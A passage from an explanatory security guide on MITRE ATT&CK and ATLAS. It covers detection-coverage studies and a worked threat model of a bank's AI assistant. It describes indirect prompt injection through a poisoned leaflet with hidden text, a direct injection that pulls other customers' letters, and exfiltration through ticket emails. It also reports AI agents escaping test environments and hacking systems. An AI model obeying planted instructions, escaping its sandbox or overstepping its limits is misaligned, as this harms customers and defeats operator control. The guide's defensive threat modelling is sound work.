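The simplest rule is to choose the catalogue by what the attacker targets. The fraud against the bookkeeper deceives a person, so ATT&CK is enough. If the criminal instead sends a deepfake to a bank's face check, the analyst needs ATLAS because the target is a model, as it was in the Shanghai tax fraud.

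Some malware makes the adversary's use of AI visible to the victim. LAMEHUG, which VentureBeat attributes to the Russian group Fancy Bear, sends requests to a language model on Hugging Face while it runs and receives commands for exploring the victim's computer. Because these commands are not in the malware file, a scanner that examines the file before it runs can't find them. But the requests cross the victim's network, and a connection to Hugging Face would be worth investigating in an office where nobody develops AI. ATLAS covers this kind of traffic under AI Service API (AML.T0096).

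### Intrusions with no human adversary

In all these cases, a person wanted the break-in to happen, but that may not always be true. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. ATT&CK and ATLAS both define a tactic as an adversary's goal, so it isn't obvious how to record an intrusion that no adversary ordered.

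The individual steps of an attack by an AI agent are easy to classify in ATT&CK. If an agent enters a company through a flaw in its website, the company can identify Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) from its logs and make the same repair as after any other break-in. Most tactics also apply if one reads them as the purpose of a step within the attack. An agent that tries to get a password it needs for its task is engaged in Credential Access, whatever the task and whether or not anyone would call the agent an adversary.

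It's harder to describe the intrusion as a whole. MITRE ATT&CK defines a campaign as intrusion activity over a certain period with common targets and objectives. The definition doesn't require a named group, so MITRE could include such a case. But when MITRE doesn't know who was responsible, it refers to "threat actors", which would be misleading for a company whose test went wrong. The objective might also be odd, since an agent could break into a system because it had to get through that system to reach the answer to a test question. A column such as Exfiltration would then show what the agent took but not why.

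ATLAS techniques describe what an adversary does to an AI system, such as hiding instructions in a web page. They don't cover an agent that leaves its test environment without such interference, so a developer could check every technique and still miss this risk. To account for it, the developer would have to treat the agent itself as a possible intruder and ask what it could reach if it ignored its instructions.

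The main change for other firms is in how they judge who might attack them. Threat models often rank adversaries by motive, and a small firm with nothing worth stealing may reasonably expect little interest from spies. But an AI agent outside its test environment might enter the firm's server just because the server is reachable. Motive is then a poor guide to the risk, and the firm has to consider which of its systems are open to the internet and how quickly it would notice an intruder.

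## Endpoint security products: do they give the same attack the same label?

Endpoint security products monitor computers such as laptops and servers, and most of them detect intruders using rules. A rule is a query that searches records of each computer's activity and raises an alarm when something matches. Vendors usually label each rule with one or more ATT&CK technique numbers, so that the analyst who receives the alarm can see what the intruder may be trying to do.

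Firms also use ATT&CK technique numbers to measure their coverage. They colour a technique's cell in the matrix green if they have a detection rule labelled with its number. Comparing products this way makes sense only if products that detect the same attack give it the same number. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that products often give the same attack different numbers.

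### How a rule gets its label

One Carbon Black rule looks for the Windows program wevtutil.exe running a command that clears a log. Intruders clear logs to hide what they have done, so the rule has the label Indicator Removal (T1070). Administrators sometimes run similar commands for good reasons, and the rule makes exceptions for two common cases. An intruder who knew the exceptions might be able to word the command to fit one.

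Analysts typically choose a rule's label by their own judgement. The label doesn't affect what the rule detects, so a vendor could replace T1070 with any other number and get the same alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), Sigma, a free collection of rules with many contributors, made a large change to its labels on 29 April 2026, when it re-tagged its rules to ATT&CK version 19. That version had split Defense Evasion into two tactics. A firm using Sigma could have seen its ATT&CK chart change overnight without detecting anything new.

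Many teams colour the matrix in ATT&CK Navigator, a free MITRE tool that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends for recording what a team can detect. Some charts give more detail than green or red. A scorecard offered on the page for SANS's *SEC536*, a security course, has separate ratings for the quality of the data, what the team can see in it, and what its rules detect. A team can then distinguish a technique for which it has no data from one for which it has data but no rule.

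### Coverage in four sets of rules

Virkud and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022, and added Sigma for comparison. They used ATT&CK version 11, which had 191 techniques, and ignored sub-techniques because the vendors rarely used them in labels.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of the 191 | Share counting only high-scoring rules |
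|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46%, by severity |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25%, by risk |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26%, by risk or severity |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62%, by criticality |

The last column uses scores that the rules' authors assign, so it is a poor basis for ranking the products, but it shows how much of the coverage depends on rules that their authors rate low or medium. One Splunk rule raises an alarm whenever someone uses curl or wget, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk gives the rule a confidence of 10 out of 100 and a risk of 1 out of 100, but it is enough to turn Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) green.

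The three commercial products looked rather similar in the techniques they covered. Together they covered 138, so Carbon Black and Splunk must have had at least 67 in common. No commercial product had a rule for the other 53. Three researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each of these to find out why, and some techniques had more than one reason.

| Probable reason for having no rule | Techniques | Example |
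|---|---|---|
| Known detection methods work badly | 21 | Execution Guardrails (T1480): malware that runs only on its intended target |
| The target is not an endpoint | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure (T1584) |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| MITRE's detection advice is too vague | 9 | Data from Configuration Repository (T1602) |
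| The activity happens on someone else's platform | 8 | Gather Victim Org Information (T1591) |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure (T1578) |
| The activity is in hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions (T1200) |
| The activity involves removable media | 3 | Data from Removable Media (T1025) |
| The activity depends on human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for Information (T1598) |
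| Unknown | 2 | Browser Information Discovery (T1217) |

These explanations come from the researchers, not the vendors, but they are plausible. MITRE warns that detection is difficult for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. To show full coverage of the matrix, a vendor would have to add rules that raise constant false alarms or claim to detect activity that its product cannot observe, so a lower figure may just mean that the vendor was more careful.

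### The same threat under different numbers

To compare labels, the researchers looked for rules whose descriptions name a particular threat, such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a group of hackers. They found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products named. For 19 of these threats, no two products had a technique in common, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Overall, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that all three products named, the three agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

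These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The rules for FIN7, a criminal group, are labelled with 14 techniques between them and have none in common. But FIN7 does many things during an attack, so both labels could be right if one product detects how the group gets in and another detects how it takes data out.

Comparing rules that react to the same behaviour is a fairer test. Meterpreter is a program that intruders use to control a computer. Virkud and colleagues identified one command associated with it that would set off a rule in each of the three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label this Access Token Manipulation (T1134), because the intruder is trying to borrow another user's permissions. Splunk uses Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Create or Modify System Process (T1543), which are also defensible labels.

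The labels on two almost identical rules for nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, differ in a more worrying way. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under Command and Control, while Splunk uses Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. From the same record, an investigator using Elastic might conclude that an intruder was sending orders to the machine, while one using Splunk might conclude that data was leaving the firm and start preparing to notify customers.

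Labels can also differ within one product. Carbon Black has two rules for the NotPetya malware, and any activity that triggers the narrower rule also triggers the broader one. Only the broader rule has the label OS Credential Dumping (T1003).

The examples show that rules for the same behaviour can have different labels, but the researchers don't report how often this happens. When they discussed the results with MITRE, one staff member argued that the variety might even be good. Virkud and colleagues accept that it does little harm when an experienced analyst reads a label as an explanation, but they object to counting the labels. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that some of its customers take 90% coverage to mean they are 90% secure.

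The rules in the study are now four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. More recently, the security company Conifers examined 14,652 detections in its customers' systems. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 47% of the detections in the average organisation needed attention. Some had faulty logic or searched the wrong data, some relied on data that had stopped arriving, and others were duplicates or so noisy that analysts ignored them. All still appeared as deployed on coverage charts.

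Conifers reports average coverage of 64%, but it counts only the techniques relevant to each organisation, so the figure doesn't mean that products have improved since 2022. The company studied only its own customers, and it also argues that closing the gaps requires AI.

### Two products that each cover half a matrix

Suppose a matrix has 20 techniques and an intruder can carry out each one by five methods, for 100 methods in all. Product A has rules for techniques 1 to 10 and product B for techniques 7 to 16, so both vendors can advertise 50% coverage. Each product detects two of the five methods for each technique it covers. Both products cover techniques 7 to 10, but they detect only two of the same methods, one for technique 7 and one for technique 8.

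| | Product A | Product B | In common | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered, out of 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Ways detected, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 38 |

A firm that bought both products would have a matrix 80% green and would still miss 62 of the 100 ways. The real products had more techniques in common than A and B do, but that is weak evidence of how many detections they shared.

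Inconsistent labels can also cause the opposite mistake. If A and B both detected the nslookup command but labelled it differently, as Elastic and Splunk do, the chart would show them covering two different techniques. A consultant might then advise a firm that already had A to buy B as well, which would turn another cell green on the firm's chart but add no protection against this attack.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

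One detection rule rarely covers every way to carry out a technique. For example, intruders use the Windows feature that runs programs at set times to restart their malware. ATT&CK lists this technique as Scheduled Task (T1053.005). They can create the task with the program schtasks.exe, a PowerShell script or a file that defines the task, or by editing the Windows Registry, where the system keeps its settings. A rule that looks only for schtasks.exe would miss an intruder who edits the Registry directly.

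*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, proposes counting the ways of carrying out a technique, which it calls implementations. An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out incidental details such as the name of the task. If a technique has eight known implementations and a firm's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

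The Center also measures each detection's robustness, which is how hard it is to evade, and its precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. In the bookkeeper's case, a rule that looks for the fake invoice's file name would be precise, but the intruder could defeat it by renaming the file. An alarm on the browser's password store would be more robust, because it is hard to steal the saved passwords without opening the store. It would be less precise if the firm's backup software also opens the store.

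The free Detection Coverage Calculator computes all three measures for rules in Sigma's format. It relies on a catalogue of implementations that the Center built from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests that imitate attacks. A language model did much of the work of breaking this material into steps.

This is clearly better than a green cell, but the fraction depends on how many implementations the catalogue lists. If someone discovers another way to create a scheduled task, 2/8 becomes 2/9 although the firm's rules are no worse. The fraction also gives common and rare implementations the same weight. The calculator analyses rules rather than running attacks, so a rule could score well even if the firm no longer receives the data it needs.

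A firm can test a security product by imitating an attack and seeing whether an alarm goes off. MITRE has tested products in a similar way since 2018, re-enacting known groups' attacks in a controlled environment, as *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) describes. Vendors often turn the results into coverage percentages for their advertising, even though MITRE advises buyers to look at how a product detected each step.

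### How well people and language models agree

Vendors write their rules separately, so some inconsistency is likely. Researchers have also measured agreement between people labelling the same text. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters because most techniques are rare. If two people each assigned a technique to a random 10% of sentences, they would agree on 82% of them, mostly because neither had assigned it.

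In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), researchers labelling incident reports reached an average kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but fell short of their 0.7 target on 49 of them. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports 0.76 for people who followed a written guideline addressing the usual causes of disagreement. Checking someone else's labels isn't much easier. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers who judged whether existing labels were correct reached 0.67 on a version of kappa that counts near agreement as partly right.

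These values suggest that people can label attacks fairly consistently if they look at the same evidence and follow the same instructions. A shared guideline for rule writers would probably help more than further warnings about coverage. None of the values is comparable with the 12.5% for security products, which is not corrected for chance and includes rules for different behaviour.

Language models also have trouble distinguishing some of the same techniques. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used models to judge which techniques appear in collections of network traffic. In two of the collections, the models split two against two in 23 cases, typically because different techniques leave similar traces. For example, web traffic can indicate either Application Layer Protocol (T1071) or Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041).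 Elastic and Splunk differed on much the same choice.

Overlap between techniques doesn't explain every labelling error. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) examined automated labelling of reports on three attacks. For the Log4j attack, 19 of the 24 techniques that the software wrongly added shared a tactic with the nearest correct technique, but for SolarWinds only 6 of 15 did.

Virkud and colleagues suggested software that recommends labels for rules, and *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) uses language models to do this. If all vendors used the same tool, their labels would be more consistent, but they could all make the same mistake.

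### What carries over to ATLAS

No study seems to have measured how much of ATLAS security products cover, or how well people or language models agree when they label incidents with it. The closest work, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), proposes its own classification of AI security incidents. Three of its authors used it to label five incidents and reached an average agreement of 0.71. Agreement between a language model and the human coders was only about 0.55. Five incidents are too few to support firm conclusions, and the human coders had helped design the categories.

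*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) is much larger. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope, and the researchers treated unanimous answers as more reliable. Choosing among 20 broad categories is probably easier than choosing among ATLAS's 178 techniques and sub-techniques.

Labels are likely to vary at least as much in ATLAS as in ATT&CK. Suppose an intruder adds an instruction to a file that an agent reads every time it starts. One analyst might label this AI Agent Context Poisoning and another Modify AI Agent Configuration, depending on whether they see the file as memory or as settings. A simple test would be to have several analysts label the 18 incidents in ATLAS from their descriptions, without seeing MITRE's labels, and compare the results.

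Full coverage is as unrealistic for ATLAS as for ATT&CK, because some techniques, such as training a stand-in model, happen where the firm can't see them. Other ATLAS techniques are visible but what the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) calls ambiguous, meaning that the available data don't show whether the intent is malicious. For example, an agent that sends an email may be following instructions from its user or from an adversary, and the record of the email looks the same either way.

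Implementation coverage would be especially useful for prompt injection, though harder to define. Because an adversary can word the instruction in endless ways, it would be better to count the routes by which it can reach the model, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of another tool. A product that screened emails and web pages but not documents or tool output would then score 2/4, whereas an ATLAS chart would show only a green cell.

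Robustness also carries over well. An attacker can easily evade a filter for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" by rewording them. A rule that reacts when an agent reads an outside email and then sends customer records to a new address is harder to evade, because sending the records is the purpose of the attack. The rule's precision would depend on how often the bookkeeper legitimately asks for the same thing.

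The tools for testing this are at an early stage. In May 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense described its first playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code lets testers choose which model to attack, which matters because an injection that fails against one model may work on another. So a firm that changes the model behind its agent would have to repeat the tests, even if its detection rules stayed the same.

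## A worked threat model of one AI assistant

A threat model starts from a particular system, unlike a coverage chart, which starts from a matrix. The system in this constructed example is an assistant that a bank adds to its mobile app, where logged-in customers can ask about fees, cards and insurance. The assistant uses a hosted language model, which an outside provider runs on its own computers, charging the bank for each request. The assistant can search a store of documents and open service tickets, which are requests for the bank's staff to handle. Before launch, the bank's security team has to work out how someone might misuse the assistant, which defences to build and which risks to accept.

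### Parts, accounts and points of trust

The team begins by drawing the system, because no catalogue can supply that diagram. The assistant has five main parts: the app with its login, an assistant server, the hosted model, the document store and the ticket system. The server, an ordinary program, sends the model each question with the developers' instructions and the customer's name, phone number and account number. The model returns either an answer or a request to search the store or open a ticket. The server carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

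The store holds product leaflets, staff procedures and copies of letters to customers. Every night it also copies leaflets from the website of an insurer whose travel policies the bank sells. Each ticket has a contact field, and the ticket system emails a confirmation to whatever address is in that field.

| Data flow | Account | Who can influence the content | What the bank takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
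| Customer to assistant server | The customer's login | Anyone with the password | The person is the customer |
| Assistant server to hosted model | The bank's API key | The customer, and whoever wrote the documents | The provider keeps chats private |
| Document store to assistant server | One service account that can read every folder | Bank staff and the insurer | Documents contain information, not orders |
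| Assistant server to ticket system | One service account that can open a ticket for any customer | The model | The customer asked for the ticket |
| Ticket system to email | The ticket system's mailbox | Whoever filled in the contact field | The address belongs to the customer |

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party into a part that relies on it. Dehghantanha (2026) maps these boundaries for language models with tools and document search, drawing on more than 20 studies and reports from 2023 to 2025. The paper finds that such systems open new routes for indirect prompt injection. The bank's nightly import is one of these routes. The import was harmless while only people read the leaflets, so nobody had treated the insurer's website as part of the bank's security.

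The drawing also shows that the bank needs to ask the model's provider whether it trains on its customers' chats. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE guide to securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), advises that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the information is now part of the model. If the provider doesn't train on the chats, they could still leak from its logs, but not from the model's weights.

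### Choosing ATLAS entries

The platform labels rule out only nine of the 178 ATLAS entries, those labelled only Predictive AI. A team that thought of the assistant as a chatbot, as customers will, could wrongly drop more by keeping only the Generative AI and Enterprise entries. It would lose the 27 labelled only Agentic AI, including AI Agent Tool Invocation, which covers misuse of the ticket tool.

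Asking who could act on each entry is more useful. The bank doesn't train the model, so it can do little about poisoned training data except question the provider. The table shows a sample of the team's decisions, with labels from the MITRE ATLAS file.

| ATLAS entry | Platform labels | Maturity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Enterprise | Realized | Include |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Realized | Include |
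| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Demonstrated | Include |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Agentic AI | Demonstrated | Include |
| Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Agentic AI | Feasible | Include: a spending limit is cheap |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) | All three AI labels | Feasible | Include: false tickets would waste staff time |
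| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | All three AI labels | Realized | Ask the provider |
| Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Predictive AI | Realized | Leave out, unless the login uses a face check |

The ATLAS website has had a maturity filter since the spring, according to Cunningham and Dotter. The team uses it to decide what to discuss first, and keeps the two entries rated Feasible because defending against them takes few resources.

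The team can record its choices in ATLAS Navigator, one of the free tools that Vectra AI recommends. As in ATT&CK Navigator, users can add notes to the coloured cells and save the result as a file, called a layer. The notes matter more than the colours here, because a grey cell could mean either "not applicable" or "ask the provider", which somebody needs to follow up.

The team also has to read the technique descriptions, because the labels alone leave out some questions it should consider. Under AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040), MITRE points out that many products share the same hosted models and therefore the same weaknesses. An intruder could open an account with the bank's provider, practise on the same model for weeks without leaving any record at the bank, and target the bank only once the attack works.

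The July revision of AI Agent Tool Invocation adds that an agent may trigger actions through links that open other applications. The bank's developers had counted two tools, search and tickets, but the assistant in effect has a third if a link in its answer can open the app's payment page with the amount and recipient filled in.

### Adding ATT&CK techniques for accounts, servers and suppliers

ATT&CK supplies the attacks that don't depend on the model. For customers' accounts, the team adds Valid Accounts (T1078) and Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539). The assistant server can be reached from the internet through the app, so the team also includes Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). The server holds the API key and the passwords of both service accounts, which makes Unsecured Credentials (T1552) relevant. An intruder who found the API key could run up the bank's bill or sell the access.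 The ATLAS entry on AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) describes services that resell access to models, some of it from hijacked accounts.

Suppliers are easy to forget because they don't appear in the bank's own list of machines. Trusted Relationship (T1199) covers intruders who reach one organisation through another that is already connected to it. The technique fits the insurer only loosely, since the insurer has no login at the bank and just publishes files that the bank collects. The model provider also needs an entry, because a break-in there could expose every customer's chats.

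The team records which releases it used. MITRE has already released a minor update to ATT&CK v20, 20.1, so someone should check both lists again before launch.

### Two attack paths

The team joins the techniques into paths, because a list doesn't show which ones an adversary could combine. It uses Attack Flow, a format and drawing tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Each box in a diagram is an action, such as a technique, and the arrows show which action makes the next one possible. The Center's *Blog Posts* page describes version 4 as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows that both engineers and executives can use. The same kind of diagram works for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

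In one attack path, an intruder buys a customer's stolen password from a criminal market and logs in to the app. In the chat, the intruder claims to be a bank employee checking the archive and tells the assistant to find letters to people with a certain surname. The model writes the search request, and the server runs it with the service account, which can read every folder. The letters appear in the chat, with other customers' names, addresses and account numbers.

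The other path starts with a poisoned document and requires no account at the bank. The intruder gets into the insurer's website and adds a line of white text to a travel leaflet. That night the bank's document store copies the leaflet. When a customer later asks whether her policy covers a cancelled flight, the search returns it. The model follows the hidden instruction to open a ticket containing the customer's details, with the intruder's address in the contact field. The ticket system then emails the intruder a confirmation that includes those details.

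Both paths work because the server does whatever the model requests, using accounts that can reach every customer. In a diagram, the paths meet at that server, which makes it the best place to spend money. The team might have missed this if it had worked through the techniques one at a time, because prompt injection would have looked like the main problem each time.

### Looking up defences

D3FEND's diagram tool, CAD, which MITRE released with version 1.0 of D3FEND, is useful at this step. A user drags the parts of a system onto a canvas, connects them and chooses a D3FEND class for each, such as User Account. The tool can then use the links in D3FEND to suggest attacks and defences for each part. It also checks for connections that D3FEND's vocabulary doesn't define, which may catch a mislabelled arrow.

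According to MITRE, the D3FEND website has offered search, inference and Navigator exports for ATT&CK and ATLAS together since July 2026, so the bank's team can look up the ATT&CK and ATLAS parts of an attack path in one place. D3FEND returns useful countermeasures for the stolen login, including Account Locking and User Account Permissions. It returns nothing for prompt injection, because it has no artifacts for the ATLAS entries and doesn't yet include the new ATT&CK entries.

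Another approach, SAFE-AI by Kressel and colleagues, connects threats from ATLAS to security controls in SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that US federal agencies use. It divides an AI system into four elements: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. For each threat, a table lists the relevant controls under each element, explains the concern and describes the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

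For example, the table lists AC-06, least privilege, under all four elements for Sensitive Information Disclosure. For Data Poisoning, the controls under the data element include SI-10, which requires a system to check its inputs. MITRE's D3FEND Resources page maps SP 800-53 controls to D3FEND techniques, so an analyst can go from an ATLAS threat to a control in SAFE-AI, then to a countermeasure in D3FEND.

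This indirect route loses precision at each stage. "Least privilege" is good advice for almost any system, so someone still has to notice that the bank's problem is one service account with access to every letter. The table is also uneven. For Model Poisoning, it lists only one supply chain control, although the text beside it also recommends access control and continuous testing. SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, before ATLAS gained most of its entries on agents. Its copy of the matrix still uses the name LLM Plugin Compromise for what is now AI Agent Tool Invocation.

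After comparing these lists, the team makes four changes to the design:

- The server fetches letters with the rights of the logged-in customer, so a search for someone else's letters fails whatever the model requests.
- The ticket system sends confirmations only to the address in the customer's record.
- The customer has to approve each ticket on a screen that shows its full text and that the server, not the model, produces.
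- The import removes hidden text from the insurer's leaflets, and an employee reviews any leaflet that has changed.

None of these measures requires a better model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly advises companies that deploy agents to use established, deterministic measures, such as least privilege and isolated environments. A deterministic measure gives the same result every time, unlike a model that decides whether to trust a sentence. The review of leaflets is the weakest of the four because it depends on an employee's attention.

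### Choosing tests

The team must now test whether the defences work. MITRE Caldera is free software that imitates an adversary by running chosen techniques in sequence on test machines. It suits the ordinary IT parts of the threat model, where it can check, for example, what an intruder could reach from the assistant server. According to MITRE's fact sheet on ATLAS, two Caldera plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, add ATLAS techniques and profiles of adversaries who target AI. D3FEND's diagram tool can import a report of a Caldera run and match its steps to D3FEND classes, so the team can add the results to its existing diagram.

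For prompt injection, the team could use the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's playbooks. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter were still planning to publish the code and connect it to Caldera through new plugins. A bank that can't wait could write its own test by hiding a harmless instruction in a test leaflet, asking the assistant about travel insurance and checking whether it tries to open a ticket. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this kind of attack agent hijacking and warns that many agents are vulnerable to it.

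One attempt isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose a hidden instruction works 5% of the time. The chance that it fails in all of *n* independent attempts is 0.95ⁿ, so one attempt would miss the problem 95% of the time, 20 attempts 36% of the time, and 60 attempts about 5% of the time. Yet if 200 customers a day asked about travel insurance, the instruction would work on about ten of them. The test results are also weak evidence about an instruction with different wording.

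The server's rules are much easier to test. If the server refuses to fetch another customer's letter, it should refuse however the intruder phrases the request. The team needs to test each route to the letters, but not thousands of phrasings. This is another reason to put the important defences outside the model.

### The finished model

In the table, "server rule" means a restriction that the assistant server or ticket system enforces without consulting the model.

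| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK | Main defence | Test | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen login** | | | | | |
| The intruder logs in | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Valid Accounts (T1078) | D3FEND: Multi-factor Authentication, Account Locking | Log in from a new phone with only the password | Customers who also give away the second factor |
| The intruder tells the model to search for other people | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | None that the team relies on | Repeat several wordings 60 times each | New wordings |
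| The search returns their letters | AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | D3FEND: User Account Permissions, as a server rule | Request a second test customer's letter by every route | The first customer's own letters |
| The letters appear in the chat | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | None | ATLAS: AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Check that the log names each document | Logging reveals a leak but doesn't stop it |
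| **Poisoned document** | | | | | |
| The intruder alters the leaflet | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Trusted Relationship (T1199), loosely | Removal of hidden text, and review | Import a leaflet with white text | The break-in at the insurer; harmful text in plain view |
| The model follows the leaflet | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | None that the team relies on | Repeat several wordings 60 times each | New wordings and new versions of the model |
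| The model opens a ticket | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | None | Server rule: the customer approves the text | Try to open a ticket without approval | Customers who approve without reading |
| The confirmation goes to the intruder | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), loosely | Server rule: use only the address in the record | Put a test address in the contact field | Staff who write to an address in the ticket's text |
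| Variant: the assistant repeats a false phone number from the leaflet | User Harm (AML.T0048.003) | None | Server rule: show only numbers from the bank's own list | Plant a false number | Other false advice |

The ATLAS identifiers follow release 2026.07. That release also references two of the ATT&CK techniques, T1078 and T1213, and Rees's guide to ATT&CK version 20 lists both prompt injection techniques. The two loose matches, T1199 and T1048, are older techniques that the team should look up in ATT&CK 20.1 before it files the table.

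The last row came from asking what the intruder could do if every ticket defence worked. A leaflet could tell customers to make claims by calling a number that a criminal answers. The assistant would be working correctly when it quoted the leaflet. The log would show only an ordinary search of the store, and the text might not be hidden, so only an employee who knew the insurer's real number would spot the change. The phone number rule helps, but a leaflet can give bad advice in many other ways.

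The table doesn't cover what a criminal does with stolen details, such as applying for a loan in a customer's name. MITRE now has a separate catalogue of fraud tactics and techniques, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3). A bank would probably want to use it to continue the stolen-login path.

The team also can't test the model provider's own security. Kressel and colleagues call the controls on an outside AI service hybrid, because the customer and the provider each carry out part of them, and advise organisations to settle who is responsible for which part. The bank therefore needs to settle in the contract who can read the chats, how long the provider keeps them, and whether the provider will announce a new version of the model in time for the bank to repeat its tests.

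### Documented uses and official guidance

SAFE-AI is the most detailed published example of this kind of work. It identifies 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect and gives assessors questions to ask the people who run a system. It is meant to fit into the security reviews that US agencies already carry out, so assessors don't have to learn a new procedure. But it is MITRE's own work, and it states that its views aren't an official government position.

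When it came out, NIST had no equivalent guidance. NIST has since begun to write overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a discussion draft from January, covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. It assumes that they already have NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. It would be sensible for the bank to put standard controls in place first too, since a prompt filter would add little protection if the service accounts still had default passwords.

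When NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, respondents cited frameworks including ATLAS, SP 800-53 and lists from OWASP, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Their most common requests included limited credentials for each agent, least privilege across its tools and a deterministic layer that enforces policy. The bank's server rules are a small version of such a layer.

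Five of the 16 companies in the project that expanded ATLAS were banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Cunningham and Dotter don't report how these banks use ATLAS on their own assistants. Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for threat modelling but places it in its "Assess" category, which is for things worth exploring rather than things it advises everyone to adopt. This shows that practitioners take ATLAS seriously, but it is weaker evidence that threat models made with it miss fewer attacks than those made without it.

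### Likelihood, cost and errors without an adversary

The finished table doesn't show which path to fix if the bank can afford to fix only one. Suppose the team guesses that the stolen-login attack would happen four times a year and cost $20,000 each time, while the poisoned document would work once in ten years and cost $500,000. The expected yearly losses are $80,000 and $50,000, so the bank would fix the stolen-login path. If the poisoned document worked once in two years instead, its expected yearly loss would be $250,000, and the bank would fix that path.

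Nothing in ATT&CK or ATLAS shows which guess is right. The bank may know from its fraud records how often criminals steal customers' passwords, but it has no such history for poisoned leaflets. D3FEND's diagram tool can display attacks in a risk matrix, but the user has to supply the impact and likelihood of each one, so the matrix is only as accurate as those guesses. The cost of each defence is missing too. Checking every changed leaflet might take an employee an hour a week, whereas the rule on confirmation addresses might take a developer one afternoon.

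The method also misses harm that nobody intends. For example, the store might still contain last year's fee table, and the assistant might quote it to a thousand customers. The bank may have to refund them, but there was no adversary and so no technique to record. Kressel and colleagues mention this limit and say that accidental threats can have similar consequences to attacks and belong in the defence of an AI system. NIST's list of AI risks, which they reproduce, includes confabulation, where a model confidently states something false.

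Recent official guidance deals with such cases more directly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the US government's new term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

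The bank's existing defences can cover part of this gap. If the model misunderstands a customer and tries to open a ticket to close an account, the customer can stop it on the approval screen, just as in an attack. There is no such check for a wrong fee, so the bank needs someone to keep the documents up to date, and regular tests that compare the assistant's answers with the correct ones.

### What STRIDE, OWASP and NIST supply instead

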